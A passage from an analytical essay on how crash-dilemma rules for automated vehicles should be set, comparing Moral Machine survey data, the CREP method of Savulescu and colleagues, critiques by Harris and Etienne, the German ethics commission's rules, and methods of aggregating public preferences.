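With automated vehicles, this check gives a result its designers don't want. People say that cars should minimise deaths, but they would rather buy cars that protect their own passengers. If their choices as buyers are the better guide, their true preference is for protecting passengers. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane instead regard this as free-riding, and say that governments may use incentives or even coercion to overcome it. Their view is reasonable, but it is a moral judgement about which preference deserves respect, made before any comparison with ethical theories.

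The Moral Machine data pass this screening fairly easily. Defenders of this position acknowledge that the players chose to take part and that most were young, educated men. But about 490,000 players answered questions about themselves, and none of the six characteristics covered, such as age, sex and political views, reversed any of the nine preferences. Dilemmas presented in words gave the same results as those presented in pictures. These checks are useful, but they can't show how people who would never play such a game would answer. The screening also accepted answers from a game that gave players no way to ask for equal treatment.

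The deliberators then check the remaining judgements against ethical theories, and they have to decide which theories to use. They could use the principles most popular with the public, which would make the policy more legitimate, or the theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, which would give it a better justification. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane favour the philosophers' theories but would also give some weight to popularity, because a policy built on theories unrelated to what people think would lose legitimacy.

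The more theories support a public judgement, the more it should shape policy. One reason is that people who disagree about ethics can then each accept the policy for their own reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Another is that nobody knows for certain which theory is correct, so a policy that fits most of them is safer than one that depends on a single theory. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane admit that this second argument is more controversial. If all or even most reasonable theories reject a judgement, the deliberators should dismiss it, however popular it is.

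Members of the public deliberate first, in citizens' juries or assemblies where feasible, to clarify what people mean by their judgements and why they hold them. A smaller group then works out the policy. It includes experts in fields such as ethics, law and psychology, and may also include ordinary citizens and the people whom the policy affects most. Its members act as the public's representatives, so a policymaker who believes that age should never matter has to set that belief aside and examine whether the ethical theories support the public's judgement about age. The policy then goes through the ordinary democratic process, which can still reject it.

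Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, argue that this can make a policy more legitimate than a referendum would. Their case study is whether health services should take account of patients' responsibility for their own illness. Surveys, focus groups and juries can bring out the reasons and conditions behind people's opinions, which a referendum's coarse answer leaves out. This advantage depends on someone convening the juries. For crash dilemmas, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane did the deliberating themselves, so their results illustrate the method but do not test it.

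### What "morally robust" means

A policy is morally robust if widely shared judgements and several ethical theories both support it and it still holds up after screening for bias. This is more demanding than two other kinds of robustness in the same debate.

In one common sense, survey results are robust if people give the same answers when the wording changes. CREP requires this robustness at the screening stage, but it isn't enough, because a prejudice can be stable too. People who would save their own ethnic group first might say so however a researcher phrased the question.

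A collective choice can also be robust in that different voting rules select the same winner. The averaged model of Noothigattu and colleagues is robust in this way under most familiar rules, but it would also favour people of higher status, so agreement among voting rules isn't evidence that a choice is morally acceptable. CREP doesn't require this kind of robustness, because its deliberators don't set policy by counting votes.

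### Four preferences and three theories

To show how CREP works, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane take three preferences from the Moral Machine (for saving more people, the young and women) and add a preference for saving people without disabilities, which the game didn't test. They compare each with three ethical theories. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. Contractualists, in a simplified version of Rawls's view, would follow the rule people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in the crash. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others.

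| Preference | Public support | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Kantians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | 75.5% of Moral Machine choices | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
| Save the young | 74.5% of Moral Machine choices | Yes | Probably, if the difference in age is large | No | Undecided |
| Save women | 56% of Moral Machine choices | No | No | No | Fails |
| Save people without disabilities | Most participants in a small survey about newborns | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is extreme | No | Undecided |

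**Number of lives.** Suppose a vehicle can save either one person or five. Someone behind the veil does best if the vehicle saves the five, because her chance of survival is then five in six, whereas a coin toss would give her one in two. The philosopher John Taurek nevertheless argued for tossing a coin, because it gives each of the six the same chance. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane take strict Kantian equality to imply this too. They note that the German ethics commission interpreted the Kantian view differently, as forbidding a vehicle to change course and sacrifice someone who was not involved.

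Very few people agree with Taurek. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016) asked online participants, most of them in the United States, whether a lifeboat should rescue five people or one. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane report that 107 of 109 chose the five and two would have tossed a coin. The original article gives 88 of 90, which is also 98%. The sample was small, and Arora and colleagues warn that the answers may be uncritical first reactions, but a better survey is unlikely to overturn such a large majority. The public, utilitarians and contractualists all favour saving more people, so this position keeps that preference despite the Kantian objection.

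**Sex.** The preference for saving women is excluded because none of the three theories supports it. A contractualist who might turn out to be either a man or a woman would want an equal chance for each. The utilitarian case against the preference is a little less clear, because women live longer than men on average in most countries, which gives a utilitarian who counts years of life a slight reason to save them. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane treat the future value of men's and women's lives as broadly equal, which is reasonable if small differences don't matter.

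**Age.** A utilitarian would usually save the younger person, who has more life ahead. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) argues that a contractualist would do the same. He imagines a ventilator that could give a 20-year-old another 60 years or a 60-year-old another 20. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient would gain an average of 30 years if the younger one got the ventilator, 10 if the older one did, and 20 if the doctors tossed a coin.

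The 2021 paper is more cautious. It suggests saving a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but perhaps tossing a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. The evidence for the coin toss is a question from the lifeboat survey about two newborns, one of whom would live for 40 years and the other for 41. Two thirds of participants chose to toss a coin. But Arora and colleagues chose newborns to set the question of age aside, and participants did not answer from behind a veil of ignorance. Although the result suggests that people ignore small differences in benefit, it is weak evidence of how they would compare a child with a young adult.

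Age also combines two separate considerations, how many years a person stands to gain and how much good life they have already had. Savulescu reports that people strongly favour giving a ventilator to the younger of two patients even when both would gain the same number of years. A utilitarian has no reason to do that, but Savulescu suggests that the younger patient may deserve the ventilator more, having had less of a good life so far.

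Most participants in the lifeboat survey favoured a baby without a disability, even when the other baby's disability was mild. Whether a utilitarian should agree depends on how the disability affects well-being. Surveys have found that disabled people are often highly satisfied with their lives, although many people assume that disability makes life much worse. People are also bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled. A contractualist might toss a coin between a blind person and a sighted one but prefer a conscious person to one who is permanently unconscious. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane leave the matter open until there is better evidence on the effects of particular disabilities.

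These results don't help with the case of the car with failed brakes, where the numbers are equal and whether to keep the preference for saving the young is still undecided. The worked cases also don't cover the preference for sparing people who cross legally, though Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane say that responsibility for the danger deserves attention and expect utilitarians and contractualists to disagree about it. CREP avoids some of the mistakes a vote can make, but so far it gives less guidance in the hard cases.

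The principle of saving more people can still guide many decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson drew up an algorithm for rationing ventilators, with a compulsory first stage that aims to save as many patients as possible. Treating ten patients who each have an 80% chance of surviving with a ventilator saves eight on average, while treating ten who each have a 20% chance saves two. Patients who need a ventilator for two weeks instead of six also free it sooner for others. Later stages are optional and can include a lottery or some weight for age, depending on a society's values. A crash default could have the same structure, with a first stage that minimises expected deaths and a further rule for ties.

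However, Savulescu acknowledges that he and Wilkinson did not try to bring theories and public values into equilibrium when they designed the algorithm. They made saving the most people compulsory because it was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine data and seemed the least controversial, which is close to how one would choose a lowest-common-denominator rule.

### When the theories disagree

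CREP works best when the theories mostly agree. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane admit that they have no "ready recipe" for a fairly widespread judgement that some theories support and others reject. They say that a policy based on such a judgement may be legitimate but has only a qualified moral justification.

Their one suggestion is to give more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. This would often produce an answer, but it counts public opinion twice, first as the judgement under examination and then as a reason to trust the theories that agree with it. Any theory that accommodated a popular prejudice would gain weight, which the comparison with theories was meant to prevent.

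In his 2025 article, Savulescu moves back towards Rawls. He writes that when theories and intuitions conflict, we should sometimes modify the theories and sometimes the intuitions, but he says it is not yet clear how to decide which.

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, propose using human rights as a tie-breaker when the public's judgements and the ethical theories do not lead to a clear verdict. According to Hölzer's (2025) review of the book in *Enter Technico*, they reason that this should provoke little opposition because human rights express a long-standing international agreement on fundamental values, reached through a slow and difficult process. Where the evidence about public preferences comes from one region, Paulo and Kirchmair would use that region's human rights.

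Paulo and Kirchmair's main example is age. Moral Machine players preferred to save the young, but in a smaller survey that offered equal treatment as an option, 61.1% wanted vehicles to treat the young and the old equally. Ethical theories also disagree, since utilitarians would favour the young and Kantians would prohibit any distinction by age. Paulo and Kirchmair then turn to the right to equality and the duty not to discriminate, which in most jurisdictions includes a ban on age discrimination, and conclude that vehicles should ignore age.

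Hölzer, who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, finds the proposal promising but has several objections. Paulo and Kirchmair hold that a policy has more support the more it reflects public preferences and the more it fits moral theories, but they leave the balancing of the two largely unspecified. They don't say how many theories it takes to outweigh a large majority, so it is unclear when there is a tie to break. Hölzer also observes that judgements and theories correct each other in Rawls's method, whereas this proposal risks merely adding them up.

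His other main objection is that human rights may not add anything new. A Kantian already opposes distinctions based on personal features because people have equal dignity, and the right to non-discrimination seems to express much the same idea. If so, the tie-breaker counts the Kantian argument twice. CREP also already lets deliberators consult declarations and guidelines, so human rights could have entered the comparison before the tie.

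One could reply that a tie-breaker doesn't have to be a new moral argument. It only has to settle a dispute in a way that the losing side can accept, and human rights have a legal authority that no ethical theory has. But this makes the tie-breaker more a matter of legitimacy than of moral justification. It also fits awkwardly with the 2024 chapter by Paulo and colleagues, including Kirchmair, in which they argued that a moral preference is not wrong merely because it conflicts with the law, since one could equally conclude that the law should change. They also held that new laws must respect constitutional rights, but described this as only the legal perspective.

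The law on age is also less clear than the example suggests. According to Savulescu, many people in Britain believed during the pandemic that an age limit for ventilators would be unlawful discrimination, though others disputed this. Doctors instead used frailty, which in his view was a proxy for patients' chances of survival and their expected length and quality of life. A ban on using age directly may therefore still allow other criteria that have much the same effect.

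Even a clear ban would only remove an option. Hölzer points out that several policies may be compatible with human rights, and the tie-breaker gives no way to choose among them. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) make a similar point about impartiality in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. A programmer who follows impartiality knows what to ignore but still needs a further rule to decide what the vehicle should do, such as choosing at random or staying on course. In their survey, staying on course was the most popular additional rule.

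Under that rule, the car with failed brakes would kill the three elderly pedestrians, just as it would if it favoured the young, but their age would not be the reason. If the elderly people had been in the car and the younger ones on the crossing, the car would have killed the younger ones.

### How much depends on the choice of theories

Whether the theories tie over age depends on which ones are counted. In Hölzer's account of the example, Paulo and Kirchmair weigh just two theories against each other, utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Savulescu adds contractualism, which he thinks favours the young, so he finds two theories and a strong public preference on the same side. He would have less need of a tie-breaker, and his version of the procedure could lead to the opposite policy.

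The support for saving more people is also less broad than it seems. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the people in danger always has the best chance of surviving under the rule that saves the most of them, so on this question the simplified contractualism must lead to the same answer as a utilitarianism that counts lives. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane mention research in which people's choices behind a veil of ignorance closely resembled utilitarian ones. They take this as support for the shared conclusion, but it is also a reason not to count the two theories as independent.

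Other versions of contractualism would give different results. Arora and colleagues describe a disagreement over what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance if two patients needed the same treatment. Peter Singer and his co-authors think people would maximise their chances by treating the patient with the better prognosis. John Harris thinks people would be more cautious and prefer a random choice. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues that Rawls's theory leads to maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome for anyone is the least bad.

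Suppose staying on course would leave each of five pedestrians with a 20% chance of survival, while swerving would leave one cyclist with a 10% chance and everyone else unharmed. On average, four people die if the vehicle stays on course and 0.9 if it swerves. If outcomes are measured by the chance of survival, maximin still favours staying on course, because the worst-off person then has a 20% chance instead of 10%. If anyone the vehicle hits is certain to die, the worst outcome is the same either way, and maximin alone gives no reason to save five people over one. If the deliberators used this version of contractualism, utilitarianism would be the only one of the three theories to clearly support saving more people.

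Savulescu accepts that a complete exercise would include more than three theories. Nyholm (2018), in an overview of the ethics of crashes, also considers virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. Savulescu discusses Harris's "fair innings" view, on which everyone has an equal claim to life-saving resources until they have lived a reasonable span, perhaps 70 or 80 years. This view would support saving a child over a 90-year-old but not a 20-year-old over a 60-year-old. A longer list would make the comparison fairer, but CREP has no rule for how finely to divide the theories. A committee that lists two kinds of utilitarianism and only one kind of Kantian ethics biases the result towards utilitarianism.

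The public's judgements don't change the result in any of the worked cases. If the deliberators had ignored the surveys and followed whatever most of the three theories clearly supported, they would still have accepted the preference for saving more people, rejected the one for saving women, and left age and disability open. Public support does make the first of these results more legitimate. It could also change the result where the theories are evenly split, but CREP has no procedure for those cases.

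Some judgements would pass with almost any choice of theories. Probably no serious ethical theory would let a vehicle choose its victims by ethnicity or religion, for example. Deliberators could test the other judgements by repeating the comparison with several lists of theories and keeping only the judgements that pass every time. That would answer the charge that they had determined the result in advance by choosing the list. But a list that includes maximin and strict Kantian equality could remove even the preference for saving more people from the default, although 98% of participants in the lifeboat survey chose to save more people.

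## Third position: public preferences have no authority over who is spared

CREP lets ethical theories overrule the public's judgements. Several critics go further and give those judgements no authority over whom a vehicle spares. They deny that a majority's wish to save one group is in itself a reason to program a vehicle to save that group. They can still accept that surveys are useful for other purposes, such as predicting whether people will buy the vehicles.

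### Harris's four steps

The moral philosopher John Harris made the most hostile attack in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He calls Awad and colleagues "Moral Machinists" and reconstructs their argument in four steps:

1. Find out what public morality prefers in a crash dilemma.
2. Claim on that basis that the public accepts these preferences.
3. Infer from the public's acceptance that it is morally permissible to act on them.
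4. Program vehicles to spare some people and kill others accordingly.

Harris thinks every step fails. He does not object to basing law on public morality, as Paulo and colleagues explain in a reply to him, but he denies that researchers can discover it through an online game. Public morality in his sense develops slowly, through history, literature, art and personal experience. A player who clicks on one of two pictures may be expressing a considered judgement or a prejudice, and the data don't separate the two.

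Quick answers in a game also do not amount to acceptance of a policy. The 2015 surveys support Harris on this point, since participants mostly approved of sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians but not of a law requiring it.

Even if the public really accepted a crash policy, that wouldn't make it morally permissible, because majorities can be wrong. Harris compares basing the policy on public preferences to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer, and he alludes to Hitler's former popularity.

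His objection to the last step comes from English law. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their comatose cabin boy to save themselves and a third man. More than a century later, judges allowed surgeons in Manchester to separate conjoined twins, which would kill the weaker twin and save the stronger, but only after examining that particular case at length. Harris concludes that a mature democracy doesn't let people kill the innocent whenever it seems necessary, and that settling such questions in advance for every future crash is naive.

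The four steps describe *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* better than they describe the Moral Machine, which, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* notes, began as a purely descriptive project. Harris also objects that a vehicle's occupants may not expose innocent road users to death to avoid a risk to themselves. That is a fair objection to vehicles that always protect their passengers, but Moral Machine players slightly preferred to spare pedestrians.

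Paulo and colleagues also dispute the legal argument. They point out that the judges in the twins' case departed somewhat from the old rule that necessity is no defence to murder, and that German law treats such cases differently. The classic example in German law is the plank of Carneades. Two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one, and the second to arrive pushes the other off. He acts unlawfully, but the law excuses him from punishment because it would be too much to demand that he give up his own life. Paulo and colleagues think German law would have to excuse the sailors who killed the cabin boy for the same reason.

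This excuse is hard to extend to vehicles, since a programmer at a desk is in no danger. On a conservative reading of German law, only the person whose own life is at stake may claim it. Paulo and colleagues warn that, without new legislation, a vehicle might have to let two groups die when it could have saved one by killing the other. They add that the European Court of Human Rights requires states to protect people from avoidable dangers, which might oblige a state to have the vehicle save one group. This is a good answer to the claim that existing law has already settled the matter, but it shows only that legislators need to write a rule, which they could do without consulting a survey.

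### Etienne on uninformed beliefs

Etienne (2020), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, warns against both using the Moral Machine to set norms and its whole approach to ethics. His central claim is that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". According to Rigley's (2022) summary of the article, which has the same title, Etienne objects that the players were disproportionately tech-savvy, that nobody can check whether their answers reflect what they think is most ethical, and that they gave first reactions without reasoning about what was right.

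Suppose a thousand players each choose, at first sight, to spare a doctor over a homeless person. Adding up their answers shows how common the reaction is, but it doesn't give a reason for it, because no player had to give one. Twelve people who discussed the case for an afternoon might notice that they had assumed the doctor would go on to save other lives, and ask whether that should matter. Etienne thinks people should deal with ethical questions by reasoning and debating, as the twelve do, and that everyone has a right to her own opinion. In the abstract for a University of Oxford talk, he calls theories of computational social choice a great danger for democracies.

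One could reply that the answers have moral value because they measure how much good people think each outcome does. A vehicle that followed them would then maximise utility, and a utilitarian could call its behaviour ethical. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) considers this reply but notes that people may base their preferences on something other than utility. A player who spares an executive may simply admire executives, and vehicles programmed with such answers would act on that bias.

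Etienne's claim about knowledge most weakens the argument that a vote is likely to be accurate. It weakens Procaccia's democratic argument less, because that argument doesn't require voters to know the right answer. The claim is also compatible with CREP, in which a survey comes first and people then have to give reasons.

Etienne also opposes letting automated systems make ethical decisions at all. They are not moral agents, so he thinks the chain of moral responsibility breaks down when they choose who dies. He would leave these decisions to human drivers. But a vehicle that drives itself has no driver, so this is an argument against automated vehicles, and Etienne accepts that. He adds that the money spent on developing them could relieve starvation, and that they would save some people only by killing others who would have survived if humans had been driving.

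Rigley finds this part of the article less compelling, and the point about responsibility has a reasonable answer. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that responsibility moves from the motorist to manufacturers, operators, and the bodies that make policy and law. It compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags. A death from a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it took every precaution that people could reasonably expect.

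### The German commission's rules

Harris and Etienne mainly criticise the use of the data, whereas the German commission worked out an alternative based on individual rights. The transport minister appointed its 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives of Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, which heard outside experts but did not survey the public.

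The ninth of its twenty rules, on unavoidable accidents, bans "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another and states that people involved in creating traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". It is more tentative about numbers: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

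| Conflict | The commission's view |
|---|---|
| A person against an animal or property | Protect the person |
| People who differ in age, sex or health | Ignore the difference |
| One person who is safe against several in danger | Do not sacrifice the one to save the others |
| Several people already in danger, not all of whom can survive | Choosing the fewest deaths seems reasonable, but the members did not fully agree |
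| The vehicle's user against other people | The user has no duty to sacrifice her life, but those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved |

The ban on sacrificing one person for others follows a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent people on board as mere instruments for saving others. If a passenger has a right not to be used in this way, a survey can't remove that right, however many people would approve of using her.

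The commission nevertheless thought that programming a vehicle in advance differs from shooting down an airliner. Nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that minimises casualties can be in the interest of everyone, including the people it later kills. Compulsory vaccination is similar, because it reduces the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, draws the same contrast with the airliner in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He says the members concluded after long debate that reducing casualties could be justified.

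The argument has a demanding condition, since the commission wrote that the program must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". A rule that favours the larger group does more for people who usually travel with others than for someone who always cycles alone, and it may make the cyclist worse off in a crash dilemma. Taken literally, the condition would exclude nearly every rule that counts lives. If the condition required only that automated driving as a whole make everyone safer, the rule would be easier to defend, but the argument would then support automated vehicles in general, not this particular way of dividing the remaining harm.

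The commission also refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. It was more sympathetic to counting lives when several people are already in immediate danger, but it did not reach a consensus and recommended further study. It left open how to distinguish reducing casualties from offsetting victims against one another.

Even when the numbers are equal, as in the case of the car with failed brakes, an engineer could defend either manoeuvre from the commission's rules. The ban on personal distinctions rules out considering the victims' ages. The passengers take part in creating the risk by riding in the car, which suggests that the car should not sacrifice the three pedestrians for them. But the pedestrians are crossing against the signal, so one could argue that they also take part in creating the risk. The commission also says that users have no duty to give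 up their own lives.

The commission's eighth rule states that choices between one human life and another depend on the actual situation and cannot be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. The report describes a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff and die in their place. If a programmer makes that choice, even correctly, someone else has decided that the driver will die. The commission saw this as risking a paternalistic state that prescribes the correct ethical action. The same worry applies when a majority of voters decides. But it also applies to any default, and the vehicle still has to do something when it meets the children.

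### The political alternative

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that most of this debate starts from the wrong question. A driver whose brakes fail can ask the moral question of what she should do, given that other people's interests matter for their own sake. An automated vehicle can't ask itself anything, because it is only part of a transport system that a community designs. The community has to ask what *we* should do to achieve our ends with the means we have, which Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues call a political question. It remains political even if a single legislator answers it, because the answer is justified by how well it serves the community's ends.

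They call their view political minimalism because it doesn't prescribe the ends that laws should serve. Each community ranks its own ends, such as order, well-being, freedom and justice, and a law is good to the extent that it promotes them. Legislators should take citizens' moral opinions into account as social facts when looking for a workable policy, but those opinions don't determine which policy is correct.

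For example, a community may want its traffic laws to save as many lives as possible. Pedestrians are more vulnerable in a collision, so prioritising their safety may save the most lives in most circumstances. Parliament could then require all vehicles to do so. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues argue that this doesn't favour one part of society over another, since all of us can walk one day and ride in a car the next. Moral Machine players' slight preference for pedestrians is a much weaker reason for such a rule. A community that valued freedom far above safety, as some do in their gun laws, could choose a different rule.

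Philosophers have no special authority on this view either. Even if they discovered the correct moral theory and told parliament what it implied for vehicles, other experts would still deny it, and legislators would have to decide how to proceed despite the disagreement. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also reject the idea that the problem is one of social choice, which they find in earlier work by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. In their view, treating it that way would require legislators to have a way to turn everyone's preferences into every piece of regulation, which is neither practical nor how politics works.

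In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends the role of morality against Himmelreich's version of the political argument. Himmelreich doubts that a solution based on contested moral principles would win broad acceptance. Keeling replies that laws against theft and murder also rest partly on moral arguments, and the public accepts them. He agrees that a default needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because if society preferred an immoral rule, there would be a moral reason to reject it. Similarly, if killing someone is worse than letting someone die, that is a reason to program vehicles accordingly, whatever most people think.

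This is also a serious problem for political minimalism. A community might rank the dominance of one ethnic group among its highest ends. A default that spared members of that group first would serve that end well, so political minimalism would apparently have to count it as good politics. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues could still condemn it morally, since they accept that people can judge any political decision from a moral point of view. But they hold that the political point of view should usually take precedence in regulating vehicles. A ban like the German commission's on personal distinctions gives better protection, because it applies whatever the community wants.

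Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues regard finding out what a community's ends are as mainly an empirical matter, and they do not say how to do it. They accept that surveys can give legislators useful information about people's values. But they expect more from consensus conferences, where citizens talk with experts and deliberate about the public good instead of reporting their own views on crashes.

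### What the replies establish

If public preferences have no authority, the default must come from another source, and the usual candidate is expert moral judgement. But experts rely on intuitions too. The German commission began its explanation of why vehicles should protect highly developed animals before property by noting that people treat the two differently "purely intuitively". Foot started from what she found obvious about the tram driver. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), whom Paulo and colleagues quote, looked for a level of philosophical expertise that makes moral judgements less sensitive to the order and framing of cases, and had "yet to find empirical evidence of it".

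This counts against excluding the public, but it doesn't show that the public's judgements are reliable. If a misleading description sways everybody in the same direction, asking more people won't correct the error. But researchers can use surveys to test for such effects and discard the judgements that depend on them, which a philosopher who consults only her own intuitions can't do. To this limited extent, the reply supports survey data over private reflection.

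Another reply is that ethical theories conflict, so somebody has to choose between them. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but he regrets that German citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. It is hard to see why 14 appointees should settle a question their expertise has failed to settle. But this argument supports a public role in general, which an elected parliament or a citizens' jury could also provide.

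Survey data would have a stronger claim to authority if they addressed the question that divided the experts, which the Moral Machine does only in part. Its players strongly preferred to save more lives and hardly cared whether the car had to swerve, which suggests that many would reject the commission's ban on sacrificing one person to save several. But the game never included a bystander on the pavement, away from traffic, and people may feel differently about killing her.

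The political philosopher David Miller offers a more direct argument for collecting such data. Paulo and colleagues cite his view that a theory of justice should be tested partly against evidence of what people ordinarily believe about justice. Well-designed surveys can provide that evidence, though they wouldn't replace the theory. They would have to ask people both what they think is just and which outcome they prefer.

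A default crash rule exposes all road users to a risk of death that they can't opt out of. People who have to live under such a rule are entitled to help make it, even if experts alone would have made a better one. This argument from democratic legitimacy doesn't depend on anyone's moral insight. Hölzer says that Paulo and Kirchmair want "broad public debate" to settle questions of justice and risk in traffic. They think philosophers should assist by formulating principles, explaining what they imply and criticising arguments.

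The German commission gave the public a smaller role. It said that people are entitled to information about new technologies, and that an independent body should review the guidance for programming vehicles. Information alone gives people no say in the rule. A defender of the commission could reply that its report was only advice and that Germany's elected parliament made the law in 2021. If a law passed by an elected parliament is enough to make a default legitimate, no survey of moral preferences is needed.

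Legitimacy is therefore a much stronger reason to give the public a role than to use survey data. Voters can remove a government whose rule they reject, and members of a citizens' jury know what they are deciding and hear one another's reasons. Moral Machine players could not remove whoever used their answers, did not know what they were deciding, and did not hear one another's reasons. Most also lived outside any given country that might use their answers. A representative survey of a country's residents would avoid this last problem, but legislators would still need their own reason to adopt the majority's preference.

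## Whether agreement shows that a rule is right or only that it is widely shared

Legislators would have a good reason to adopt the majority's preference if majority support made it likely to be right. According to the lowest-common-denominator objection, agreement is not evidence that a rule is right. On this view, a default based on agreement keeps only uncontroversial content, which is too little to settle a hard case, and has nothing to support it except the number of people who share it.

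A proposal is usually more likely to produce either a thin rule or a merely popular one. Requiring unanimity keeps only what everyone accepts, so the result is likely to be thin. Majority votes and averages give an answer however divided people are, so the result isn't thin, but it may be merely popular. CREP runs some of both risks, since its screening removes content but what survives has more than popularity to support it.

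### How thin a unanimous rule would be

Under strict unanimity everyone has a veto, so adding people can only reduce the number of principles in the rule. If each person independently has a 99% chance of accepting a principle, a group of 100 will all accept it about 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never will. If the two participants in the lifeboat survey who chose a coin toss had a veto, the default could not even be to save five lives rather than one.

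A usable rule therefore has to rest on less than unanimous agreement, and its content depends on the threshold chosen. The Moral Machine results illustrate the problem but give a legislator no basis for choosing a threshold. They are also shares of choices, not of people. A threshold of 75% keeps only the preferences for sparing humans and for sparing more lives. A threshold of 70% adds the preference for sparing the young, which produces exactly the three "building blocks" that the Moral Machine team proposed. At two thirds, the rule would also favour executives over homeless people.

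People can also agree on a principle and mean different things by it. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane point out that many moral theories accept the equal standing of persons but interpret it in radically different ways. Utilitarians count each person's happiness equally, Kantians appeal to a common dignity, and egalitarians call for equal exposure to risk. All three could endorse a law requiring vehicles to respect everyone's equal standing but still disagree about whether a vehicle should save five people or toss a coin.

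### Why popularity alone doesn't justify a rule

On the day the Moral Machine results appeared, an article in The Conversation argued that a car's decision is not justified just because it correlates with other people's views. Its example was a human driver who, after an accident, says in her defence only that most people would have hit the same pedestrian. We would still want to know why they would have, and whether their reason was good.

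*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* makes the same objection in more general terms. People's preferences are facts about people, and deriving what a vehicle ought to do from such facts alone commits the naturalistic fallacy. The paper expresses doubt that any method of aggregating preferences can avoid this. But an argument from public opinion can avoid the fallacy if it includes a moral or epistemic premise, such as that widely shared judgements are usually correct, or that people should be able to accept the rules they live under. Whether the argument succeeds then depends on that premise.

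The Moral Machine team wrote in *Behavioral Scientist* that it does not believe "what is popular is always right". Its practical reason for consulting the public is that people may refuse to use vehicles whose rules they dislike, a point also made in *The Moral Psychology of AI*. This isn't evidence that the public is right, because people might equally refuse to use a vehicle whose rules didn't reflect their prejudices.

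### What "the consensus" is depends on the method

We have to know what the consensus is before we can ask whether it is right. Suppose a society wants to decide how much weight its vehicles should give to youth, using positive numbers for favouring the young, zero for ignoring age and negative numbers for favouring the old. Forty per cent of its members choose +3, 35% choose zero and 25% choose −1.

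| Method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.95 | 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) |
| Plurality | +3 | The largest group chose it |
| Median | 0 | The person in the middle of the range chose it |
| Majority vote on each age preference | Reject both | 60% don't want to favour the young, and 75% don't want to favour the old |
| Unanimity | No rule | No weight is acceptable to everyone |

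The mean and the plurality favour the young, while the median and the majority votes reject any age preference. All are familiar ways of combining opinions, and a newspaper could report any of these results as what the public wants.

As with voters A, B and C, the mean depends on how large people's weights are. If the 40% had chosen +0.6 instead of +3, the mean would have been slightly negative and vehicles would have favoured the old, although nobody had changed sides. The median would still have been zero. The mean also produces a weight, +0.95, that no member of this society chose, so one can't even defend it as popular. (*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how fairly such averages treat different groups.)

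The problem with plurality is that the largest group may be a minority. The online forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a moral conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong, uses a similar method. After 18 hours, a program makes the most upvoted comment the verdict. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) criticises this practice, arguing that moral judgements are too contested and context-dependent for simple consensus to settle them.

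The form of the question can also make a rule look more widely shared than it is. If a survey forced people in this society to choose between a young victim and an old one, the 35% who want to ignore age would have to pick one. If they picked at random, 57.5% of all answers would favour the young. A researcher would then report a clear majority for sparing the young in a society where 60% of people don't want vehicles to do that.

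The theorem of Noothigattu and colleagues applies only after someone has chosen the mean, so it doesn't show which method to use. The choice of method matters most for the contested preferences, and someone has to defend it with an argument that doesn't appeal to the consensus.

### When agreement is evidence

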